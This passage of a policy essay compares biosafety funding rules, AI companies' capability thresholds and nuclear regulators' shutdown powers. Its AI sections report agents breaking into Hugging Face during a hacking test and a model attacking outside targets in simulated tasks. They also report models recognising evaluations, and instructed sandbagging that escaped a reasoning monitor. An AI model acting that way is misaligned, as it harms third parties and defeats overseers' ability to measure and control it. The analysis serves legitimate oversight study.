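They had little time to interpret it. In May 2025, the month the policy was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a replacement and suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research in the meantime. NIH carried out the suspension in June. According to the University of Maine's *Research Compliance* page, NIH also said it would end support for such work by foreign bodies in "countries of concern" or in countries with inadequate oversight. The 2024 categories remained in use in at least one place, as the two questions the California committee was still answering in February 2026.

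The administration missed deadlines under the order, Reason reported in September 2025. The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research with a biological agent if the work produces, or is likely enough to produce, one of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

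- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

Whether a project can go ahead depends on how likely such an outcome is. If experts would consider it possible but highly unlikely, the project needs no special review. If there is a "non-trivial likelihood", the project counts as potentially dangerous, and a new independent federal body must check that it doesn't meet the definition of banned research. If there is a "substantial risk", the research counts as dangerous, and the government won't fund it. The policy gives no number for any of these phrases, whereas Karnofsky's weapons tripwire had a figure of roughly 10 percent. The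 line between reviewable and forbidden work therefore lies somewhere between "non-trivial" and "substantial".

The scientist leading a project makes the first classification and must attest to it in writing. The institution needs a review committee of at least five experts with no conflict of interest, although the policy doesn't say whether a salary from the same university counts as a conflict. The federal body may audit up to a quarter of the attestations that a project is not dangerous. A scientist or institution that makes a false attestation can lose its current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

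*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the HHS office for health emergencies, presents the policy's standard as a clear replacement for subjective ones. That is hard to accept, because the policy opens by describing research whose benefits never justify the risk, then adds in a footnote that reviewers should weigh the benefit of developing medical countermeasures. Lipsitch said officials could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive", in a *Science* report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

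Work that NIH has identified as potentially dangerous remains paused until the agency writes its own requirements. About 40 projects have been on hold since 2025, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so critics think many of these projects pose little risk of a pandemic. Some of the others involve antibodies and have no direct connection with a pathogen.

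The policy gave agencies 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance, though its introduction allows 180 days. Harvard Medical School's list, with entries up to 16 November, included no guidance from NIH. The researchers on those 40 projects have to wait for an agency to finish its guidance, and can't end the pause by showing that their work is safe.

### When the line appears only in the results

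All these rules have to deal with experiments whose results nobody can fully predict. A scientist may make a virus more transmissible without intending to. A rule that covers only the results the scientist expects will miss such accidents, but one that covers actual results applies only after the dangerous agent exists.

In 2022, Boston University scientists altered the Covid virus and tested the result in mice. NIH rebuked the university for not asking permission first. The altered strain was less lethal than the original, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022). A reviewer deciding whether to permit the experiment would not have had this reassuring result, because it came from the experiment itself.

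The 2026 policy applies to research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed outcome, even if that outcome was unintended. Scientists must keep checking whether their work meets this definition. If it may, they must halt it immediately and notify their institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. They can face penalties for failing to recognise an unexpected result as well as for hiding one.

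That is a sensible backstop, and AI developers need something similar, because they often learn what a model can do only after training it. But the penalty also gives scientists a reason to avoid the whole subject, since one who honestly misses a surprising result risks five years without federal money. Gronvall, who had been positive about the 2024 policy, said the new one was meant to chill all research on infectious disease. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that a spokesman for ASM, the American microbiologists' society, said the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

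### Privately funded work

Boston University also told NIH that the rules on risky pathogen research didn't apply because the federal government had not funded the study, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. The dispute was partly about who had paid for the experiment, although funding doesn't affect how dangerous a virus is if it escapes.

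The gap is large, since the private sector does about a quarter of US research on human pathogens, according to a 2023 estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific. NIH and the White House have tried to cover some of this research through institutions that also take public money. NIH's draft policy would cover every relevant project at an institution with any NIH funding, whoever pays for the project. The July 2026 policy requires institutions with federal life-science money to look for dangerous work in their privately funded projects and report it every year. But it bans only the federal funding, and it only encourages companies with no federal money to set up similar oversight. According to the policy, stopping all such research would take further legislation.

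Congress has been considering the *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board. According to GAO, the board would approve federal funding for high-risk research, so it would not cover privately funded laboratories. Rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA have the same gap. NTI argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* that Congress could close it with text that already exists.

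A funding rule would be even less useful for frontier AI. The companies building the most capable models raise most of their money from investors and customers, and they could decline a grant.

### Lists or judgement

One part of the US system does bind private laboratories. Federal law regulates anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a "select agent", meaning a germ or toxin listed as especially dangerous, regardless of who funds the work. A list makes this kind of law easier to write and enforce because it is clear which agents are covered, and a company can check before it starts work.

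But a list includes only known dangers, so no list drawn up in early 2019 could have named the virus that causes Covid. Small genetic changes may also make a listed agent harmless or an unlisted one dangerous. The July 2026 policy describes itself as a shift from lists to risk for reasons like these, and its definition covers any microorganism that can cause harm. Judgement also lets a committee approve low-risk work on a dangerous organism and stop reckless work on a mild one, which neither a list nor a single number could do reliably.

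Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH official, defended the system in Senate testimony in 2024, before the 2025 order. She said it was imperfect but arguably the most rigorous oversight of pathogen research in the world (Wolinetz, 2024). She added that other governments had borrowed from it and that each of its policies had taken years of work with experts. This is a fair defence of the process, but it doesn't show that the judgements were right.

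Some researchers doubt that anyone could show that the benefits of gain-of-function research outweigh its risks. They argue that the comparison means guessing about future events with hardly any data, and that the answer will depend on how much risk the reviewer personally tolerates. GAO found no broad agreement on how far the riskiest experiments had led directly to vaccines or treatments, so the benefits are uncertain too. Others reply that engineers and regulators in many fields assess risks with incomplete data, and that reviewers can't avoid the question by declining to estimate.

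Better data on laboratory accidents would help whichever side is right. A biosafety committee rarely learns whether it set the right containment level, whereas a nuclear engineer can recalibrate a pressure gauge and measure how far it had drifted. Laboratories report accidents under different rules depending on the pathogen and the funder, some report to nobody outside their institution, and no single body collects the reports. NIH's draft policy would require institutions to post every incident report on a public website, including reports of animal bites.

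## How AI companies define and test capability tripwires

Much like biosafety reviewers, AI companies define their tripwires in words rather than numbers. Each threshold describes something that a dangerous model could do. The company runs relevant tests, and then its own staff decide whether the model fits the description.

### The thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon, with consequences on the scale of Covid or worse.

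OpenAI has a similar pair of thresholds, which it calls "High" and "Critical". According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its flagship models, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats. It is Critical if it helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering without a human.

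The companies differ more on cyberattacks. OpenAI rates a model High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It rates a model Critical if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has a single threshold, "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) report in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that Anthropic put off setting a cyber threshold in 2025 and dropped the category in February 2026, though it still runs the cyber tests.

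Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Doubling means two years' progress in one, and the gains multiply. If a normal year makes training nine times more effective, a doubled year makes it 81 times more effective. OpenAI has High and Critical levels for what it calls AI self-improvement, and Google DeepMind also has a threshold for AI research.

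Most of these thresholds trigger safeguards. At its lower weapons threshold, Anthropic maintains its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, vetting for users who need an exemption, payments to people who find ways round the defences, and tighter security for the model weights. At the higher threshold, it extends these protections to more kinds of use. At the AI-research threshold, it commits to pursuing ambitious security projects, logging all critical AI development and searching the logs for threats, and producing a risk report that at least one outside expert reviews. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not promise to meet them on its own. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models that reach its High threshold, and during development as well for those that reach Critical.

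A company would halt development only if a model crossed a capability threshold before the safeguards were ready. METR counted twelve published company policies in 2025, eight of which had some condition for halting development. The plans Anthropic sets for itself no longer include one, since the company removed its unilateral pause promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

"ASL" stands for AI Safety Level, a scale Anthropic borrowed from biosafety. Under earlier versions of its policy, when a model reached a capability threshold, the company had to move up to the next level, which had separate standards for deployment and security. The current policy relies instead on the developer making a strong argument that the model is safe. ASL-3 is now mainly the name of a set of protections.

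### From a test score to a ruling

The process often starts with a forecast. In June 2025 OpenAI warned that its models were approaching its High threshold in biology. It issued a similar warning about cybersecurity that December, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' scores had risen from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November on a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking test in which the model must find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI said it would plan as though every new model could reach High.

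OpenAI then runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached the capability level being tested. It ran four such tests on GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026, to check for High capability in biology.

| Test | Alarm score | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
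| Errors in published lab protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI based the alarm scores on the results of small groups of scientists. In three of the tests, with groups of 36, 19 and 12, it used the score that about 80 percent of the experts failed to beat. For tacit knowledge, which people learn only by doing the work, it scored the experts' most common answer to each question.

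The last column matters because Astra was trained to refuse dangerous questions, so a low score may reflect refusals rather than inability. OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer to get an upper bound. Astra crossed the alarm threshold on the tacit-knowledge test only because of this choice. With three of the four scores above the threshold, OpenAI decided to treat the model as High as a precaution, but acknowledged that further laboratory studies with people might lead it to revise that decision.

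The tests for Critical capability in biology are less direct. In one, the model had to predict how well three newly studied bat coronaviruses would enter cells carrying the receptors of 35 mammals. OpenAI set the alarm score at 0.75 on a composite scale, and the best version of Astra scored 0.45. The company admits that alarm scores are difficult to choose, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts to set them. Astra scored below the alarm level on all four tests now in use.

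OpenAI also ran expert trials for cyber that were much closer to real attacks. Its staff gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's core, and told it to find unknown flaws and break in. The experts could supervise for safety and check results but could not suggest ideas. Astra broke through the browser's defences in 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some protections in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release. Astra broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

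Irregular, an outside security company, was less emphatic. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Someone must then decide whether the test results meet the threshold. OpenAI's threshold for Critical requires success against "many" hardened critical systems. Its own staff had shown Astra succeeding against one browser and one operating system, and an outside tester had found limits, but OpenAI still classified Astra as Critical. That seems to me the sort of decision a company should make, though the wording would have let a company decide the opposite if it wanted to. An internal Safety Advisory Group then made a recommendation on the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decided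 they were good enough for release.

### What happened at the thresholds

| Date | Model | Company's finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out the weapons capability | Release with ASL-3 protections |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | High in biology | Release with stronger safeguards |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Below the AI-research threshold, but hard to rule out | A published report on sabotage risk |
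| February 2026 | OpenAI's first High model in cyber | High in cyber | Release with cyber safeguards |
| August 2026 | Astra, before release | Could not rule out Critical in cyber | A pause in some internal work |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cyber | Release with new monitoring and limited access to cyber features |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High in AI self-improvement | Release with closer monitoring |

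The company did not abandon the model in any of these cases. Only the August 2026 finding led to anything like a halt, and its effect is easy to overstate because of another event that summer. Some of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, on its latest models for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run longer, until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the two-week pause to the break-in, which did not involve Astra.

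On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra and was pausing any internal work with the model that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, a significant number of the paused jobs were still waiting, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). This was a small conditional pause, with a tripwire, a halt and a restart condition. But it stopped individual jobs rather than the model as a whole, and OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the announcement.

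The safeguards that end such a pause are harder to define than the thresholds that start it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, objects that the company's framework says little about how sure it must be that safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment". For example, when OpenAI tested attempts to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, the model refused 91.5 percent of requests, against 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged that these refusals and its other defences together "sufficiently" minimised the risk, but outsiders have no figure against which to check that judgement.

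A company can also change what a threshold triggers. According to its log of policy versions (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month that it first activated ASL-3. The change, which the company called a minor revision, removed the requirement to stop sophisticated insiders.

### Can outsiders compare the thresholds?

Anterola and colleagues tried to translate the companies' wording into common units. For cyber and biological misuse they chose expected harm, which for each type of attack is

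expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm done by a success. The AI's contribution is the total with AI minus the total without it. They then multiply by a factor for the way the company releases the model. Public access through the company's servers counts as 1, access for vetted users counts as less, and published weights can count as more.

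On cyber, they conclude that OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same amount of harm, so a common minimum is feasible. OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at the other two companies. A model can still cross one of the two similar thresholds and not the other, because OpenAI's depends on what the model can do and Google DeepMind's on how much harm would follow. In biology, there was too little evidence to set any number. AI research was the easiest of the three, since a measure of the rate of AI progress could fit the wording of all three companies. An auditor would establish the past trend and check whether a new model breaks it.

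Their cyber figures are illustrations, as they say themselves, and a rough calculation shows how much depends on the inputs. They take the world's annual cyber damage to be about $500 billion, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. If a model raised cyber damage by 1 percent, it would add $5 billion on the first figure and $166 million on the second. California's SB 53 puts the line for catastrophic damage at $1 billion, which falls between the two. (The comparison is loose, because the law counts damage from a single incident.)

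Companies often use private tests, which are hard for outsiders to audit. But a model may have seen a public test during training, which would make its score less meaningful. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it remembered from the historical record. OpenAI therefore built a private version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. One solution would be to give an independent auditor access to the private tests, though the auditor would have to keep them secret.

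### When the tests run out

A test stops being useful as a tripwire once every new model passes it, because the score no longer distinguishes a model slightly over the threshold from one far beyond it. OpenAI has retired the capture-the-flag exercise on which scores had nearly tripled in late 2025, and it is considering retiring two of the four biology tests above. Karnofsky's advice for saturated tests was to assume that the model may well have the capability.

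Replacing a test takes time and can go wrong in small ways. In an older OpenAI test of protein design, the model had to identify which of five candidate molecules would bind to a target. OpenAI didn't tell it how many would, but some early versions of the model worked out the number from a label in the test software that included the phrase "single_true". Astra later scored zero on this test, so the leak did not obviously affect the final result.

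Some thresholds have no decisive test. In early 2026, Anthropic's policy had a threshold for automating entry-level AI research. On 10 February the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The current threshold, a doubling of AI progress or the replacement of Anthropic's entire research staff, is much higher. Anthropic concedes that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

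That leaves a long period in which AI does more and more of the research without triggering a tripwire. OpenAI's lower threshold covers part of it. In September, Astra solved 78 percent of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, and the company still placed it below High. Ten weeks later, OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. A company that tested only once or twice a year could easily miss a change that fast. In 2024, Anthropic completed a round of tests three days late, then lengthened the permitted interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

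### Models that recognise a test

Models' ability to tell a test from real use has become a bigger problem since the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, read Astra's written reasoning and found that it mentioned being evaluated in 41 percent of samples at one high setting and 51 percent at the highest. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were little evidence either way. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of knowing it was being tested.

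The worst case for a tripwire is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to look less capable. OpenAI told Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the questions it had deliberately answered wrong. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate wrong answers. OpenAI accepts that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to sandbag in secret.

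GPT-6.2 Astra sandbagged on instruction, which is very different from a model doing so unprompted. Sandbagging also cannot undo a demonstrated break-in to a browser, so a positive result from an expert trial still stands. The finding casts doubt only on low scores, which companies need to show that a threshold has not been crossed. Mowshowitz has this worry about Astra's scores on the High-level biology tests, which were slightly lower than its predecessor's.

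Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often suspected that the setting was fake, and the institute doesn't yet know whether the model would have behaved better if it had believed the setting was real.

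### Many agents at once

Nearly all the thresholds describe what "a model" can do, but a company may run a model as thousands of agents at once. OpenAI's browser trial partly addressed this by letting Astra use up to 64 helpers on one target. OpenAI also considers users who split an attack into harmless-looking steps across several accounts and tools. We can learn little from either about large numbers of agents working for different people, or about agents that compound one another's mistakes.

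A threshold based on capability leaves out the number of attempts, which is N in the expected-harm formula. A model with a modest chance of success can do great damage if N is large enough, and N rises as attacks get cheaper. Irregular estimated that Astra's successful solutions cost about a third as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's. If attackers spent the same money on more attempts, the expected harm could therefore triple with no change in a company's capability rating. Google DeepMind's wording, which refers to harm, could in principle cover this increase. So could Anthropic's AI-research threshold, because it counts the combined effect of every AI system on the pace of progress.

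### "Cannot rule out" as a margin

Companies can answer much of this by acting as soon as they can't rule a capability out. They then don't need a test that proves it is there, and acting while still uncertain gives them a safety margin. OpenAI did this with Astra, tightening its controls 25 days before it concluded that the model was Critical. A company following this rule would also not be reassured by a suspicious low score, which makes sandbagging somewhat less of a problem.

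But nobody knows how wide this margin is. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for tests that would give warning before a model trained with six times as much computing power reached the threshold. In 2024 Anthropic reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not yet give confident predictions of this kind. It relied on observation and rough forecasts instead, whereas nuclear regulators would respond to such uncertainty by requiring a wider margin.

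The rule also produces false alarms. Claude Opus 4 may have triggered one, since Anthropic's later trial was inconclusive. When the response is to add safeguards, a false alarm is tolerable but still has drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors, and says the wider security changes caused great cost and delay to its research. Its checks on Astra can also interrupt legitimate users, including people defending computer systems and people running long tasks unrelated to security.

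If the response were a full stop, the same false alarm might set a company back by months and add to the pressure to explain it away. Companies have so far used the cautious rule mostly where it requires safeguards rather than a halt. The rule also stops distinguishing between models if no test can show that a new one is below the threshold. In December 2025, OpenAI was already planning as though each new model might reach its High level in cybersecurity. Safeguards then become a standing requirement, and no tripwire remains until the next level up.

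## Who can order a halt under nuclear and biosafety rules

Halt power is the authority to order work stopped even if the people doing it disagree. OpenAI used its own halt power when it paused some of its work on Astra. Nuclear and biosafety rules give this power to outsiders, and its value depends on who may order a halt, on what evidence, how fast, and who must agree to a restart. Control over the restart matters more than it may seem, because several of the best-known shutdowns happened without an order.

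### What the US reactor regulator can do

When a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down and get permission to restart it, even if the NRC issues no order. The rule in the eCFR also requires the operator to report the event, find the cause and record how it will prevent a repeat. Operators of reprocessing plants don't have to shut down if that would make the plant less safe.

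Most safety problems do not involve a safety limit, but the NRC can still modify, suspend or revoke a plant's licence if public health or safety requires it. The commissioners have authorised the director of the NRC's reactor office to sign such orders, so a single official can close a plant.

The NRC normally escalates in stages before it orders a halt. It rates inspection findings and the plant's own performance data green, white, yellow or red, in rising order of seriousness. Under the May 2026 version of its assessment manual, it sorts plants into five columns based on these ratings.

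| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing worse than green, apart from white findings the operator identified itself | Routine inspections |
| 2 | Other white results | Reviews the operator's analysis of the causes |
| 3 | One yellow result | Also checks for itself how far the problem extends |
| 4 | Several yellow results or one red | Inspects the whole organisation, obtains written commitments and considers a shutdown order |
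| 5 | Unacceptable performance | Orders a shutdown |

The exemption for white findings in column 1 gives operators a reason to look for their own faults. A plant in column 4 stays there until it has met every commitment in a letter from the NRC, even if inspectors have already closed the findings that put it there. Under the manual, those commitments should be "as clear and objective as possible".

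A plant belongs in column 5 when the NRC "lacks reasonable assurance" that the operator can or will protect the public. Grounds include repeated serious violations and managers who keep failing to fix known problems. The NRC can act when the operator has given it too little reason to think the plant is safe, without proving that an accident is likely. Some AI companies use a similar "cannot rule out" rule.

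### Peach Bottom, 1987

On 24 March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received a tip that operators were sleeping in the control room at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Investigators confirmed enough of the tip that, a week later, the NRC ordered the company running the plant to shut down its one active reactor within 36 hours. The other reactor was already down for refuelling. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), control room staff had at times slept or neglected their duties for at least five months, and managers either knew or should have known.

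The order responded to operators sleeping on duty, not to an instrument reading. The NRC's safety case for a reactor assumes that its operators are awake, so their sleeping undermined the case even while the equipment worked.

The NRC took only a week, but it could have started sooner. According to the agency's own account, in June 1985, 21 months before the order, an NRC inspector saw an operator at the reactor controls with his eyes closed and his head tilted back, apparently asleep.

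The reactors stayed shut for two years. The company had to submit a detailed plan before it could ask to restart, and the commissioners eventually voted 3 to 0 to allow it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Another commissioner abstained because he had once sat on the company's board. By then the plant had retrained its operators. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, mostly for modifications and replacement electricity, compared with a fine of $1.25 million. The NRC also proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 individual operators, its first against operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*.

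The NRC has not always been so strict. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* criticizes the agency for responding far more mildly to sleeping staff in 2007, with no apparent reason for the difference.

### Davis-Besse, 2001

Witnesses had seen the violation at Peach Bottom. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the NRC had strong grounds to suspect a dangerous fault but could confirm it only if the reactor shut down, which the owner did not want.

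The suspected fault was in the reactor's lid, a steel cap about six inches thick. Tubes pass through it to guide the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. Between November 2000 and April 2001, operators at four other reactors found cracks in these tubes. If a crack ran all the way round a tube, the pressure inside the reactor could blow the tube out of the lid, and cooling water would escape through the hole. In August 2001 the NRC sent a bulletin to the operators of all 69 US reactors of this general type. The NRC asked the operators of the 12 reactors at highest risk to inspect their tubes by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait.

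The NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, reconstructed what happened next in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002). FirstEnergy, the owner, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March 2002. It told the NRC that an extra shutdown would be expensive, might threaten Ohio's winter electricity supply and would expose inspection staff to more radiation. Specialised inspection equipment was also scarce. Before the electricity industry was deregulated in the 1990s, a company could have passed most of the cost of a forced shutdown on to its customers, but now shareholders bore more of it.

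By November, ten of the twelve high-risk reactors had carried out inspections or agreed to shut down for them, and an eleventh had a 19-day extension. Six other reactors shared Davis-Besse's design, and all six had found cracks. The staff wrote to FirstEnergy that there was "a more than reasonable likelihood" that Davis-Besse had cracks too.

On 16 November the director of the reactor office sent his superiors a draft order to shut the plant by the end of the year. The NRC's lawyers had no legal objection. On 21 November the draft went to the commissioners, with notice that the staff intended to issue it after five working days.

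The commissioners' aides asked why the reactor would be less safe on 5 January than on 31 December. The staff struggled to answer, because they had chosen the date to give plants time to arrange inspections. Almost any deadline is open to this objection, since danger rarely increases sharply overnight. The draft order already contained a better answer, which was that nobody knew the condition of the tubes and the plant should not keep running until they had been inspected.

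On 27 November a senior NRC manager called the president of FirstEnergy's nuclear company, told him about the draft order and asked what the company could offer instead. By that afternoon FirstEnergy had offered to shut down on 16 February, six weeks earlier than planned. Until then it would run the reactor 7°F cooler to slow any cracking, keep more of its backup equipment available, and give its staff extra training.

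The next day, between 12 and 16 staff members met to consider the offer. In the first vote, three wanted to issue the order rather than accept the offer. The official running the meeting then asked them to vote on whether they thought a tube would blow out, or some other serious event would happen, before 16 February. Everyone agreed that this was unlikely and that no significant safety concern ruled out running until then.

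The second question was a much easier test for FirstEnergy. The draft order would have closed the plant because the company had not shown it was safe, whereas the second vote would have closed it only if the staff expected an accident within about 11 weeks. The three dissenters told the director that they didn't feel strongly enough to file a formal objection, and he accepted the offer on 29 November. In a briefing the next day, the staff said that the plan did not explicitly meet four of the NRC's five safety principles. They kept no record of who attended the vote or how each person voted, and sent FirstEnergy their written reasons a year later.

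The plant shut down on 16 February 2002, and inspectors found cracks in five tubes. On 7 March, workers unexpectedly found that boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a crack and eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through the steel lid, leaving only a stainless-steel lining about a third of an inch thick. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the lining was not designed to hold back the pressure, and it had started to bulge. If it had given way and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

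### Who was right about the delay?

The Inspector General concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on the owner. He also found that the NRC seemed to have come to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant, although the law required much less. One senior official said the agency tried to prepare a case it was certain to win in court. The agency had no need to worry about losing in court. FirstEnergy's nuclear president had told the director that the plant would shut down voluntarily by the end of the year if the NRC's experts remained unconvinced, so a telephone call would have been enough to close it.

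The commissioners rejected most of this nine days later in a memo from their chairman, *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (Meserve, 2003). They pointed out that the bulletin had always allowed a plant to justify a later date, and that the staff had agreed unanimously that waiting until February was safe. The cracks were within the range the staff had predicted. Nobody making the decision at the NRC had known about the hole, so the commissioners called judging them by it "Monday-morning quarterbacking". They conceded that the staff should have written down their reasons sooner and made sure they understood what FirstEnergy was offering.

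The commissioners have a fair point about hindsight, but they cite the unanimous vote without mentioning the divided one before it. They also treat the accuracy of the crack forecast as a vindication, even though the forecast missed a hole in the lid, which is the kind of problem inspections are meant to find.

GAO also criticized the decision based on the evidence available at the time. The NRC had no guidance on when to order a shutdown, so the staff had used its guidance on requests to change a licence. GAO's consultants thought the staff's risk estimate was too low, and even that estimate exceeded the level the NRC generally accepts. GAO recommended that the agency write specific guidance for shutdown decisions. The NRC disagreed, and complained in a letter that GAO's draft did not give a balanced picture (NRC, 2004).

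The NRC had also relied on false information. In a 2006 agreement to avoid prosecution, FirstEnergy's nuclear company admitted the government could prove that its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. They had exaggerated how thoroughly they had inspected the lid in earlier years, according to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). A regulator that depends on the operator for its evidence can reach the wrong answer even when its reasoning is sound.

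### What the delay cost

The $28 million in that agreement was in addition to a $5.45 million NRC fine, which NRC (2006) called the largest in the agency's history. David Geisen, a former employee, received four months of home confinement, according to the Justice Department's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008). Ohio congressman Dennis Kucinich called the $28 million "a slap on the wrist", and The Vindicator's *Nuke plant owners agree to $28M fine* compared it with FirstEnergy's annual income of $878 million.

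The Justice Department said the penalty reflected the revenue that FirstEnergy had gained from the delay. Taking back only the gain is a weak deterrent, because a company that expects to get away with such a deception even some of the time still comes out ahead on average.

FirstEnergy first expected the shutdown to last two or three months and cost $15 million to $30 million. It lasted 26 months and cost $588.9 million (Allen, Simko and Cross, 2009, *Financial Impact of Nuclear Power Plants*), nearly 18 times the two penalties combined.

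The NRC never ordered this shutdown either. FirstEnergy had closed the plant to refuel it, and in March 2002 the NRC sent a letter recording six commitments that the company had to meet before restarting. *EA-03-214* (2004), the NRC letter that approved the restart, describes how the conditions grew. An NRC panel drew up a checklist and updated it three times as inspections continued. Inspectors looked at the pumps, the repair backlog and how managers treated safety, as well as the lid, which FirstEnergy replaced. The NRC also ordered annual independent assessments for the next five years.

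Other owners have closed plants themselves and then needed permission to reopen. GAO's *NRC's Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) names three such plants: Millstone, Salem and Cooper. A regulator that orders a plant to close has to defend the decision, perhaps in court. Once the plant has closed, the operator has to make the case for reopening, and loses money every week the argument lasts. The NRC was reluctant to stop Davis-Besse for six weeks on strong circumstantial evidence, but once the plant had shut, the NRC kept it closed for two years.

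### How reactor owners police each other

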